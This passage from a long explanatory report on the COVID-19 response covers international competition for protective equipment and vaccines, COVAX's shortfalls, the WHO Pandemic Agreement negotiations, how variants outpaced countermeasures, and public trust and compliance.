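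Private companies have kept developing mRNA vaccines. CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval* reports that by mid-August 2026 the FDA had approved Moderna's influenza vaccine, the first to use mRNA. Steady sales would keep factories and trained staff at work between pandemics, so a future government would have less to build from scratch. But Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*, warns that distrust of mRNA and the timing of strain selection could hold the vaccine back. Health authorities choose the strains for each northern winter in about February, early enough for slower production methods, so a manufacturer that could wait until summer has little chance to use its speed.

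## Cooperation and competition between countries

Every government wanted the same masks in spring 2020 and the same vaccines a year later, and factories could not make enough for all of them. Governments mostly competed for the supply instead of sharing it. Each had a good reason to compete, even though the result was bad for nearly everyone.

Suppose country A makes masks, country B makes gloves, and each produces 100 crates. In both countries, the first 50 crates of either item go to hospitals and save 1,000 lives. The next 50 go to less exposed workers and save 200.

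| | B exports half its gloves | B bans exports |
|---|---|---|
| A exports half its masks | A saves 2,000, B saves 2,000 | A saves 1,000, B saves 2,200 |
| A bans exports | A saves 2,200, B saves 1,000 | A saves 1,200, B saves 1,200 |

Suppose country A saves 200 more of its own people by banning exports, whatever country B does, and the same is true for B. If both ban exports, each saves 800 fewer people than if they had traded. Countries that deal with each other year after year can often avoid this outcome, because each can punish the other for cheating. That works badly in an emergency, because a minister with a shortage this week cares less about next year's goodwill, and a country that makes nothing the others need cannot punish anyone.

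The prospect of economic losses discourages countries from reporting outbreaks early, as in Wuhan. South Africa lost trade and travel within days of announcing the Omicron variant. If every country delays reporting to avoid such losses, they all get their warnings late.

### Export bans

By 23 April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports because of the pandemic, according to the World Trade Organization secretariat's note *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020). Most restrictions covered masks, medicines and equipment such as ventilators, but some extended to food and toilet paper.

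Trade law did little to stop countries from restricting exports. The main treaty on trade in goods generally forbids export bans but allows temporary ones to relieve a critical shortage of an essential product, and most medical supplies fit that description in a pandemic. Governments must notify the WTO of such measures within six months. By late April, only 13 of the 46 members with new restrictions (counting the European Union as one) had done so, so hospitals and companies had no reliable list of what they could still buy and where.

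An export ban can lower prices and increase supplies at home for a while. But the WTO warned that lower prices also discourage local production and encourage smuggling, and that one country's ban may lead others to impose their own. Shortages can also spread from one country to another. In early March, India limited exports of 26 drugs and drug ingredients, including paracetamol, partly because its manufacturers had stopped receiving ingredients they needed from China.

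Even the European Union's members blocked sales of protective equipment to one another at first. Germany banned exports on 4 March, and its customs officers held up a lorry carrying 240,000 masks to Switzerland. The EU restored trade among its members by restricting exports to other countries. On 15 March it began to require a licence for exports outside the bloc, and members then relaxed their restrictions on one another.

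### The scramble for protective equipment

China made between 40% and 60% of the world's coveralls, masks, aprons and eye protection. It needed them itself in January and February 2020, so its exports fell just as other countries started buying them. Hallett (2026) writes in *Module 5 Report*, her findings on Britain's emergency buying, that export prices for some types of Chinese equipment rose by between 32.4% and 1,252%. British officials had to pay these higher prices to get the equipment.

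The UK's four governments spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment up to June 2022, and the UK government wrote off £9.9 billion of it. Much of this loss came from buying when prices were at their peak. The health department wrote down £8.7 billion in its 2020–21 accounts, more than half of it because prices had fallen since it placed its orders.

Other losses came from poor information at home. Nobody had a national record of the equipment English hospitals already held, so buyers at first assumed the hospitals had none, and modellers set high targets to be safe. Hallett accepts that too much equipment was better than too little. International cooperation might have kept prices down, but it could not have supplied the missing stock records.

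The rush also led to unfair treatment. More than 15,000 suppliers offered equipment, and officials created a High Priority Lane for offers that came through ministers, members of parliament and senior officials. In this lane, 13% of suppliers won contracts (54 of 430), compared with 1% outside it (160 of 15,194). Officials told the Inquiry that the referred offers were better, but in the department's own incomplete figures, contracts from the lane went directly to manufacturers less often, cost more per item and had more problems. The High Court ruled the lane unlawful in 2022. Hallett found favourable treatment but no corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions. She has withheld a chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro, to protect criminal investigations, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026).

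British industry eventually filled much of the gap. The first new manufacturers delivered aprons 25 days after the government set up a team to recruit them, and between December 2020 and February 2021 domestic factories met 82% of demand. Hallett wants the country to keep more of this capacity and to buy from a wider range of countries. The WTO's economists worry that if every country makes its own masks, all of them will pay more. Some spare capacity at home is still sensible, because other governments may block exports.

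### Buying vaccines before they existed

Governments began competing for COVID-19 vaccines before any large trial had published full results. Anthony So and Joshua Woo counted orders for 7.48 billion doses that governments had placed by 15 November 2020. Just over half of those doses would go to rich countries, which had 14% of the world's people. Britain had ordered enough to vaccinate its population more than twice over.

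Ordering several vaccines was prudent for any one country, but when most of them worked, the same governments had priority for several at once. *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* cites WHO figures showing that, about four months into the rollout, high-income and upper-middle-income countries had received 87% of the first 700 million doses, and low-income countries had received 0.2%.

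### How COVAX fell behind

COVAX was supposed to prevent this by having countries buy together. WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research fund CEPI began setting it up in April 2020. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer countries. COVAX would order many different vaccines and share out the doses by population until each country had enough for 20% of its people. The target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

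| Date | Delivered by COVAX | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2021 | First 600,000 doses, to Ghana | |
| End of March 2021 | About 38 million | 100 million |
| End of 2021 | 910 to 957 million | 2 billion |
| Mid-January 2022 | 1 billion | |

The 2021 totals in *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* and *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* are both less than half the target.

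COVAX, the international pool for buying vaccines, needed rich countries to buy through it, but they could get vaccines sooner by dealing directly with manufacturers. Many joined COVAX and also signed their own contracts. UNICEF's *One year on* describes how wealthy nations bought much of the early supply before COVAX had the money to order. By the end of 2020, COVAX had raised about $2.4 billion, while the US government alone had committed about $13 billion to vaccines.

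COVAX, the international program for sharing vaccines, depended too heavily on one supplier. Nearly three-quarters of its initial supply came from the Serum Institute of India, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*. COVAX had expected as many as a billion doses from the company, the Press Herald (2022) reported. In spring 2021 a huge wave of infections hit India, and its government stopped exports. COVAX was immediately short of 90 million doses and later cut its target for the year to 930 million, according to Health Policy Watch. India had exported 66 million doses by late April, and few governments would have kept exporting while their own hospitals were running out of oxygen.

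Donations made up part of the shortfall. Of the 910 million doses in the lower count, 543 million came from countries that had bought more than they needed. Donated doses tended to arrive late and with little warning. COVAX delivered about a third of the year's total in December, too late for the Delta wave. That month, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because the doses were close to expiring. Governments also gave vaccines directly to countries they wanted to influence. *Charity or empowerment?* notes that China favoured its partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, its foreign investment programme.

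Countries also disagreed over patents. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending them for COVID-19 products, and more than 100 countries eventually supported the proposal. In *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX*, campaigners criticise COVAX for taking no position. Patents probably mattered less in the first year than know-how and equipment. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, but nobody brought a copy of its vaccine to market in 2021.

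By December 2021, low-income countries had received 73 million of the 9.72 billion doses given worldwide, about one dose for every ten people in those countries. In mid-January 2022, 36 of WHO's 194 member states had vaccinated less than 10% of their population, according to Global Issues' *UN-backed COVAX mechanism delivers its 1 billionth COVID-19 vaccine dose* (2022).

### Deaths from unequal distribution

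Using the model that gave the highest estimate of lives saved by vaccines, Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines would have saved 45% more lives in low-income countries if each had vaccinated 20% of its people by the end of 2021. They also estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had reached WHO's target of 40%. Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) simulated 152 countries sharing vaccines evenly from the start and estimated that there would have been 1.3 million fewer deaths by the end of 2021.

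Both figures are uncertain because many of these countries record only a small share of deaths. They may also be too high, since not all delivered doses are used. In spring 2021 the Democratic Republic of the Congo returned 1.3 million of its first 1.7 million doses because it could not use them before they expired. By September factories were making nearly 1.5 billion doses a month. *Towards a new model of global health justice* argues that even if rich countries had stopped giving boosters, this would not have freed enough doses to meet the global targets. By then poor countries also needed reliable delivery dates, refrigeration and staff.

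Dividing the same vaccine doses more fairly would have saved many people, but fewer than having more doses sooner. The estimates for fairer sharing are much smaller than the 8.3 million deaths that a vaccine within 100 days might have prevented, according to a similar model.

### The case for putting citizens first

Governments answer to their own citizens, whose taxes buy the vaccines. A health minister who sent doses abroad while local care homes were still waiting would have broken a duty that most people think governments have.

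The early distribution of vaccines is also partly defensible if all lives count equally. More than a fifth of Germans are over 65, compared with about 2% of Ugandans, and COVID-19 was at least a hundred times as likely to kill an infected person of 75 as one of 25. Sending the first doses to countries with many old people therefore saved more lives per dose than dividing them strictly by population would have. But this argument cannot justify vaccinating healthy young people in rich countries before elderly people and their nurses in poor ones, which was happening by the summer of 2021.

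The other defence of rich countries' vaccine orders is that they paid for factories that COVAX could not have afforded. Without the orders, poor countries might have waited even longer for doses. Paying for a factory gives a country a good claim to the first doses made there, but a weaker claim to options on several times as many doses as it can use.

Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues (2021) proposed a compromise in which a government may keep enough vaccine to reduce its COVID-19 deaths to roughly the level of a bad influenza season, but should then let the rest go where it will prevent more harm. Rich countries could have followed this rule and still protected their own old people, and doing so would have released doses months before most donations arrived.

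### What countries did share

Countries shared knowledge much better than they shared goods. By 2023, scientists had uploaded more than 15 million coronavirus genomes to the GISAID database, which let laboratories everywhere follow the virus's evolution. WHO's Solidarity trial pooled patients from 405 hospitals in 30 countries. In October 2020, with results from 11,330 people, it found that four drugs, including hydroxychloroquine and remdesivir, had little or no effect on deaths in hospital. Few countries could have recruited enough patients to establish this alone, and the result helped doctors everywhere avoid relying on treatments that did not work.

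A government that shares a viral genome or a trial result gives up no supplies. It may, however, lose trade, or bargaining power over the vaccines that companies design from the data.

### The new rules

The amended International Health Regulations do little to change governments' incentive to report outbreaks late. According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the Independent Panel wanted WHO in 2021 to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. Member states granted WHO neither power in the 2024 amendments. Even so, the United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 as a threat to its sovereignty, and Italy also rejected them. American officials said the new wording was vague enough to give WHO influence over lockdowns and other domestic health policy. But WHO's recommendations under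 the regulations remain non-binding, so it cannot order a lockdown, though a government might come under political pressure to follow its recommendations.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement deals more directly with supply. WHO's member states adopted it at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. Participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as donations. A 20% share of the 9.72 billion vaccine doses given by December 2021 would have been about 1.9 billion doses, close to COVAX's original target.

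The Agreement is not yet in force. It needs 60 ratifications, and WHO says countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". The annex would set the terms on which countries share samples and genetic data and receive some of the resulting products in return. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year. The African countries and the European Union have proposed rival systems. Both include binding contracts with manufacturers, but they differ over who would hold the data and when a company would start to owe something for using it.

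*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that under the African proposal, data would stay with countries or regions, and a company would have to sign a contract with WHO before seeing any. African negotiators want to avoid a repeat of 2021, when countries that shared data had no claim on the vaccines. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks the proposal gives them little leverage because a company can usually get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere. He would impose the obligation when a company asks to sell its product, since governments control that decision and need not prove whose data the company used. Pakistan's delegate replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely and traceable access to it.

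The experience of COVID-19 supports Love on this point. Moderna designed its vaccine from a genome on a public website, and a rule requiring companies to sign a contract first might have delayed the work by weeks. Contracts signed before any outbreak would avoid that delay, and WHO already has such contracts for pandemic influenza. But neither proposal would stop a government from blocking exports, which is how COVAX lost its largest supplier.

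In September 2026, negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. They met again from 2 to 13 November but did not finish the annex. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027* (2026) gives the May 2027 World Health Assembly as the new deadline.

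The United States is outside these talks. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. An American health official justified the decision by saying WHO had ignored a warning from Taiwan in late 2019. The World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026) reports that the United States also objected to a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness in autumn 2026, partly because of the dispute over pathogens and patents. The General Assembly still adopted the declaration.

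WHO has lost its largest donor, the United States. WHO cut its core budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and reduced its headquarters departments from 76 to 34, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤* (林, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. In May 2025 China promised WHO an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later there was no public record of any payment.

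## Variants: how the virus changed faster than the countermeasures

Companies designed the first vaccines for the virus that was spreading in Wuhan in January 2020. By the summer of 2021, when rich countries had vaccinated most of their adults, the Delta variant had replaced earlier versions almost everywhere. By January 2022, Omicron was replacing Delta. Vaccinated people still caught COVID-19, but they were much less likely to die of it.

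### Where variants come from

A virus multiplies by copying its genome, and some of the copies contain errors. At the peak of an infection a person carries billions of virus particles, and with millions of people infected, almost every possible single-letter change appears somewhere. Nearly all of them disappear. As *Acute SARS-CoV-2 infections harbor limited within-host diversity* explains, very few particles start each new infection, so a mutation that is rare in one person seldom reaches the next, and the virus as a whole usually changed slowly.

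Mutations tend to last if they help the virus spread. In 2020 hardly anyone was immune, so the successful mutations made the virus more contagious. An early example, D614G, was associated with larger amounts of virus in patients and became steadily more common in Britain that year. Once most people had antibodies from vaccination or infection, immune escape, the ability to infect people despite that immunity, became a greater advantage. A change in the shape of the spike protein can stop antibodies from attaching to it.

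Alpha and Omicron both appeared with many new mutations at once, which slow accumulation does not easily explain. The most likely source is a long infection. *Drivers of adaptive evolution during chronic SARS-CoV-2 infections* reports that all documented chronic cases were in people with severely weakened immune systems, for instance after an organ transplant, and that the virus evolved much faster in these patients. It could gather mutations for months under pressure from a weak immune response, without passing to another person. *Variable rates of SARS-CoV-2 evolution in chronic infections* mentions a patient whose virus acquired one of Alpha's characteristic mutations. But nobody has traced Alpha or Omicron to a particular patient, and unnoticed spread among people or animals could also have produced them.

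### Alpha, Delta and Omicron

Suppose each person with a new variant infects *a* times as many others as a person with the old one, and each infection takes *G* days to lead to the next. After *t* days, the ratio of new-variant cases to old-variant cases has grown by a factor of *a*^(*t*/*G*). With *a* = 1.5 and *G* = 5, the new variant goes from 1% of cases to half in 57 days. With *a* = 3, it takes 21 days.

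A variant can also spread unnoticed while total cases are falling. Suppose 10,000 people a day are catching the old version of the virus, and a lockdown lowers its reproduction number to 0.8. Another 100 a day are catching a variant with a reproduction number of 1.2. Total cases fall for two months, from 10,100 a day to about 1,600, and then rise again because the variant has taken over. Until then, anyone who looked only at the total would think the lockdown was working. Something like this happened in Kent, in south-east England, where Alpha kept growing through the lockdown of November 2020.

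| Variant | First found | Advantage over the version it replaced | Time from first English cases to half of all English cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | England, September 2020 | 29% to 130% more transmissible | About 3 months |
| Delta | India, October 2020 | Roughly 40% to 60% more transmissible | About 2 months |
| Omicron | Botswana and South Africa, November 2021 | 2 to 9 times the reproduction number | About 1 month |

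The range of estimates for how much faster Alpha spread comes from *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7, Alpha variant, in Denmark*. British advisers announced a figure of 71% on 18 December 2020, while Danish studies put it at 36% to 55%. Davies, Jarvis and colleagues (2021), in *Increased mortality in community-tested cases of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*, linked positive tests in England to death records and estimated that Alpha also raised the risk of death by 55%. The vaccines worked about as well against Alpha as against earlier strains because it evaded little immunity.

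Delta spread even faster and modestly escaped immunity. A single vaccine dose gave about 31% protection against symptomatic illness, compared with 49% against Alpha, but two doses of Pfizer's vaccine still gave 88%. WHO declared Delta a variant of concern, its highest category, on 11 May 2021, when India's enormous wave was already at its peak.

Omicron had more than 30 mutations in its spike protein. *Relative Reproduction Number of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron* (Nishiura, Ito and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the variant's reproduction number in South Africa was about four times Delta's, though with a wide margin of error. Much of this advantage came from evading existing immunity. Danish researchers who compared households found that Omicron spread only slightly better than Delta among unvaccinated people, but two to four times as well among vaccinated people.

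### South Africa's warning and the travel bans

In mid-November 2021 cases began to rise in Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg and Pretoria. Laboratories there noticed that a common PCR test was failing to detect one of its target genes. Alpha had caused the same fault but was rare in South Africa, so scientists sequenced these samples first. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) reports that on 19 November all eight samples in the first batch were found to belong to a new lineage, as were 29 of the next 32. An HIV laboratory in Botswana had independently found the same mutations during weekly checks. Botswana's scientists published their sequences on 23 November, South Africa announced the variant within about a day, and WHO named it Omicron on 26 November.

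The warning about Omicron came seven days after the first South African sequences. In Wuhan, 34 days passed between a laboratory's discovery of a new coronavirus and WHO's declaration of an emergency. Omicron was not detected much faster than the original virus. Viana and colleagues date its common ancestor to about 9 October, about six weeks before it was first sequenced, and Wuhan's doctors also needed about six weeks or a little longer to detect the original virus. South Africa and Botswana saved time mainly by publishing their findings.

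Other governments responded with travel bans. Britain stopped flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours on 26 November, and three days later the United States barred most travellers from eight countries in the region. Omicron had already reached Europe by then, as Dutch laboratories later found it in a sample from 19 November. By 16 December, 87 countries had detected it. Britain lifted its restrictions on 15 December and the United States on 31 December.

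The delay formula can also be used to estimate what a ban achieves. If a ban keeps out a share *p* of infected travellers, it postpones the local epidemic by

*T* × log₂(1/(1 − *p*)),

where *T* is the doubling time. With a doubling time of three days, keeping out half of them gains three days, and keeping out 90% gains ten. The actual bans exempted returning citizens, covered only a few countries and began after the variant had arrived, so a few days is the more likely figure.

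Delaying Omicron by a few days had some value because countries were giving booster doses. Britain gave roughly 16 million in the five weeks after WHO named Omicron, so a three-day delay would have let it boost more than a million extra people before the wave. But the travel bans damaged southern Africa's tourist season, and the loss of flights threatened deliveries of the chemicals its laboratories needed for sequencing. WHO advised against the bans, and South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for good science. Testing and quarantining arrivals from every country would have been fairer and probably more effective, and would have discouraged early reporting less.

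### The race against infection

| Event | Days after WHO named Omicron |
|---|---|
| Laboratories had found it in 87 countries | 20 |
| It caused most cases in England | About 20 |
| Britain had given about 33 million boosters of the original vaccine | About 35 |
| The FDA stopped authorising two antibody drugs | 59 |
| BA.2, a descendant of Omicron, caused most US cases | About 120 |
| The FDA authorised boosters updated for Omicron | 278 |
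| About 43% of Americans aged 65 and over had received one | 530 |

The only countermeasure that reached most people in time was another dose of the old vaccine, which restored some protection, but not for long. English researchers measured this by comparing vaccination rates among people with symptoms who tested positive and those who tested negative, since an effective vaccine should make the rate lower among the positives. According to their results, which the review *SARS-CoV-2* repeats, two doses of Pfizer's vaccine gave 65.5% protection against symptomatic Omicron after two to four weeks, but only 8.8% after 25 weeks or more. A Pfizer booster after those two doses raised protection to 67.2%, but protection fell to 45.7% after ten weeks.

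Part of this decline would have happened without a new variant, because antibody levels fall over time. *Evaluation of Waning of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine–Induced Immunity*, which pools many studies, found that nine months after the first course of vaccination, protection was still about 50% against symptomatic Delta infection but only about 9% against Omicron. Since the time since vaccination was the same, most of the gap must be due to Omicron's immune escape.

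Updated boosters were slow for reasons other than design. Pfizer and Moderna began human trials of Omicron vaccines in January 2022, but these targeted BA.1, the first form of Omicron, and BA.2 and then BA.5 replaced it during the trials. On 30 June the FDA asked for a vaccine against BA.4 and BA.5, which have the same spike protein. It authorised one two months later, based on animal tests and human data from the BA.1 version. Britain had approved a BA.1 booster in mid-August, when BA.1 had practically vanished. The American booster was a good match when it came out, but by November other Omicron descendants had overtaken BA.5. Response time is usually measured to the point when a countermeasure reaches most of the people who need it, and the updated booster never reached that point because most Americans didn't take it.

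New variants weakened antibody drugs more than vaccines. A drug contains only one or two kinds of antibody, so a couple of mutations can make it ineffective, whereas a vaccine prompts the body to make many kinds that attach to different places on the spike protein.

| Antibody drug | FDA authorisation | FDA ended or suspended use | Months in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamlanivimab | November 2020 | April 2021 | 5 |
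| Casirivimab and imdevimab | November 2020 | January 2022 | 14 |
| Bamlanivimab and etesevimab | February 2021 | January 2022 | 11 |
| Sotrovimab | May 2021 | April 2022 | 10 |
| Tixagevimab and cilgavimab | December 2021 | January 2023 | 14 |
| Bebtelovimab | February 2022 | November 2022 | 10 |

Variants made all six drugs ineffective within 14 months. This most harmed people with weak immune systems, who respond poorly to vaccines. They had relied on tixagevimab and cilgavimab for prevention and had no replacement until the FDA authorised another antibody, pemivibart, in March 2024. Leaving these patients unprotected may also have increased the number of long infections, which are the most likely source of new variants.

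Where infection is concerned, the virus changed faster than the countermeasures. Omicron took about a month to become dominant in a country, while a vaccine matched to it took nine months just to be authorised.

### Why protection against death lasted

Vaccine protection against severe illness faded much less than protection against symptomatic infection. *Duration of protection of CoronaVac plus heterologous BNT162b2 booster* followed Brazilians who had received two doses of CoronaVac, a Chinese vaccine, and a Pfizer booster. After four months, their protection against symptomatic Omicron had fallen from 63.6% to 1.7%, while their protection against hospital admission or death had fallen from 89.4% to 84.1%.

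In England, estimates of how well a third dose protected against Omicron depended on which hospital patients were counted. In *Effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines against Omicron and Delta hospitalisation*, Stowe, Andrews and colleagues (2022) found that protection against emergency admission in adults under 65 peaked at 82.4% and fell to 53.6% after 15 weeks. But Omicron was so common that many patients who tested positive were in hospital for something else, which lowered these estimates. When the team counted only patients who needed oxygen, ventilation or intensive care, protection began at about 97% and was still about 76% after 15 weeks.

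T cells are one reason that earlier immunity still protected people against severe illness from Omicron. Antibodies can block an infection at the start, whereas T cells limit the illness by killing infected cells. T cells recognise short fragments from many parts of the virus, and most of those fragments were the same in Omicron. Evolution also puts little pressure on the virus to evade T cells. People pass it on mainly in the first days of illness, before any severe illness develops, so a mutation that made the later stages worse would hardly help it spread.

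Repeated exposure added to the protection. Sun, Tempia and colleagues (2023), in *Rapidly shifting immunologic landscape and severity of SARS-CoV-2 in the Omicron era*, tested blood samples from South Africans before and after the first Omicron wave. More than half of the people tested caught the virus in that wave, and most of those already had some immunity. Afterwards, fewer than 6% had been neither infected nor vaccinated. Many people had died while others were acquiring this immunity.

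Omicron was also somewhat milder than Delta, but Hong Kong's experience suggests that immunity mattered more. Hong Kong had kept the virus out for two years, with about 200 deaths, and most of its residents over 80 were unvaccinated when Omicron arrived. About 9,000 people died there in the first five months of 2022.

Some drugs kept working because they target parts of the virus that change little. Nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of Pfizer's Paxlovid, blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to cut its proteins to size. Antibodies do not target this enzyme, so mutations in it do not help the virus escape them, and many would stop the enzyme from working. In a trial among unvaccinated people at high risk, early treatment reduced hospital admissions and deaths by almost 90%. A later trial that included vaccinated people found no clear benefit, probably because few participants became seriously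 ill even without the drug.

Measured by deaths, the virus outpaced the response in 2021 but not in later years. Alpha and Delta were deadlier than the original virus and reached most of the world before vaccines did. Excess deaths were higher in 2021 than in any other year of the pandemic. After that, immunity against severe disease built up faster than variants eroded it. WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2026) says the virus still kills people but affects health systems much less than it did in 2020 and 2021.

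### One update a year

Health authorities have updated the vaccines roughly once a year since 2022. The recommendation dates for the first four updates below come from *COVID-19 vaccine antigen composition, May 2026*, a presentation by the chair of WHO's advisory group (Haagmans, 2026).

| Vaccine target | Recommended | FDA approval or authorisation | What happened to the virus |
|---|---|---|---|
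| Original virus plus Omicron | June 2022 | 31 August 2022 | BQ.1 and its relatives overtook BA.5 in November |
| XBB.1.5 | May 2023 | 11 September 2023 | JN.1 rose from 3% to 27% of cases worldwide in four weeks that autumn |
| JN.1 or its descendant KP.2 | April 2024 | 22 August 2024 | KP.3.1.1 was already the most common US variant |
| LP.8.1 | May 2025 | 27 August 2025 | XFG reached 74% of sequences worldwide in October |
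| XFG | May 2026, by the FDA's advisers | 27 August 2026 | PJ.2.1 reached about 20% of US samples by late October |

The gap between choosing a strain and approving a vaccine is now about three months. Regulators no longer ask for a full trial of each update, and EMA (2026), the EU's medicines agency, accepts manufacturing and animal data if earlier versions of the vaccine have behaved predictably. But people receive the vaccine during the following autumn and winter, so authorities still have to guess what will be circulating about six months after they choose. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2025) reported on 28 May 2025 that LP.8.1, the strain its advisers had picked that month, was already declining.

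The vaccines' lag behind the virus usually matters little, because most recent variants are closely related. WHO reports about a twofold difference in how well antibodies block them. In May 2026 its advisers recommended keeping LP.8.1 in the vaccines although, according to EMA, that variant no longer circulated. EMA and the FDA's panel preferred XFG. Early estimates suggest that the LP.8.1 vaccine prevented 57% of emergency department visits for COVID-19, on top of any immunity people already had. The larger problem is that few people at high risk get vaccinated. WHO's *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment* describes their uptake in 2025 as very low.

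Two recent variants emerged through sudden jumps. BA.3.2 descends from a branch of Omicron that disappeared in early 2022 and reappeared in late 2024 with 53 changes in its spike protein. In people given an LP.8.1 vaccine, antibodies were 6.7 times weaker against BA.3.2 than against LP.8.1. But BA.3.2 attaches poorly to human cells and has not become dominant anywhere. PJ.2.1, nicknamed Perijove, has been spreading since May 2026, the month the FDA's panel chose XFG as the vaccine strain. idw's *New SARS-CoV-2 Variant PJ.2.1* (2026) reports German laboratory work in which PJ.2.1 attached to cells more strongly than the other variants tested, though antibodies from people given the XFG vaccine still blocked it well. So far neither variant has combined strong immune escape with efficient spread, as Omicron did in 2021.

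WHO figures in *Perijove COVID* (Greenwood, 2026) show PJ.2.1 rising from 1.4% of American samples in August to 13.8% in October. If the samples are representative, each PJ.2.1 infection led to perhaps 10% to 20% more new infections than one from a rival variant, a much smaller advantage than Omicron's. In Canada, PJ.2.1 made up nearly half of samples by early November, according to *This new COVID variant is spreading fast* (Scribner, 2026). WHO rates the added risk as low, and there is no sign that PJ.2.1 causes worse illness.

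Another sudden jump in the virus's evolution might take longer to notice than Omicron did. Reuters' *US FDA approves updated COVID vaccines for 2026-27 season* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the CDC could not publish new figures on variants in the United States because laboratories were submitting too few sequences. WHO describes growing gaps in sequencing worldwide.

A vaccine that worked against all likely variants would remove the need to guess which one will spread next. Some researchers are trying to direct the immune response at parts of the spike that rarely change, or to combine spikes from several coronaviruses in one vaccine. Others are developing nasal vaccines, which might stop the virus where it enters the body. India and China approved vaccines of this kind in 2022, but there is little evidence that they prevent much transmission. The US government set aside $5 billion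 for better vaccines and treatments in 2023, but changed its priorities in 2025. The four COVID-19 vaccines on the EU market in May 2026 each still targeted the spike of a single variant.

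## Public trust and willingness to comply

In 2025 COVID-19 vaccines still prevented serious illness, but few of the people at greatest risk were taking them. Much of the response to the pandemic depended on private decisions such as whether to get vaccinated. A government can close restaurants, but it cannot easily check whether families have cancelled gatherings or whether people with a cough have gone to work. People are more likely to cooperate if they believe what officials tell them and expect their neighbours to make the same sacrifices.

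Small differences in cooperation can decide whether an epidemic grows. Suppose the reproduction number would be 2 without precautions, and a person who takes them infects 60% fewer people. If a share *c* of the population takes them, then

*R* = 2 × (1 − 0.6*c*).

When 90% of people cooperate, *R* is 0.92 and the epidemic shrinks. When 70% cooperate, *R* is 1.16 and cases double about every 23 days, with five days between one infection and the next.

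### Trust in 177 countries

The broadest evidence comes from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), which estimated infection rates in 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021 and adjusted them for conditions such as altitude, season and income. It then compared the adjusted rates with 28 features of each country, one at a time. To limit false positives from so many tests, it counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0018 (the usual 0.05 divided by 28).

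Countries with more trust in government had fewer infections, and so did countries where more people told surveys that "most people can be trusted". If these links are causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9%. Doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3%. In richer countries, where vaccines were easier to get, both kinds of trust were also associated with higher vaccination rates. Trust in science had no significant link with infections, and neither did official scores for pandemic preparedness.

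Bollyky and colleagues warn that their study was not designed to find causes. Countries where people trust one another also tend to have less corruption and more equal incomes. Because the team tested each feature separately, the figure for trust may include some of the effect of the others. Some of the link could also run the other way, since some of the trust surveys date from 2020 and 2021, when governments may have gained trust by controlling the virus. The infection rates are uncertain too, with Afghanistan's estimated at 988 infections per 1,000 people and a range from 507 to 1,111. About 61% of the variation between countries remained unexplained.

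Some American studies measured trust before the outcomes they compared it with. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* uses surveys from 2002 to 2018, so a good response to the pandemic cannot have produced the trust it measures. Higher trust was still associated with lower mortality. In *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024) followed unvaccinated people from one survey to the next. Those with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals had roughly two to four times the odds of getting vaccinated between surveys.

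But trust can also help a virus spread. *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?* describes a cross-country study in which infections peaked early where trust was very low and where it was very high, because people who trust one another mix more freely. Trust probably reduced infections once people had good advice to follow. The 40% figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast for a more trusting world.

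### How far trust fell in the United States

Perlis and colleagues analyzed 582,634 responses from 24 rounds of an online survey and found that the share of American adults with "a lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. Trust fell in every social group they examined.

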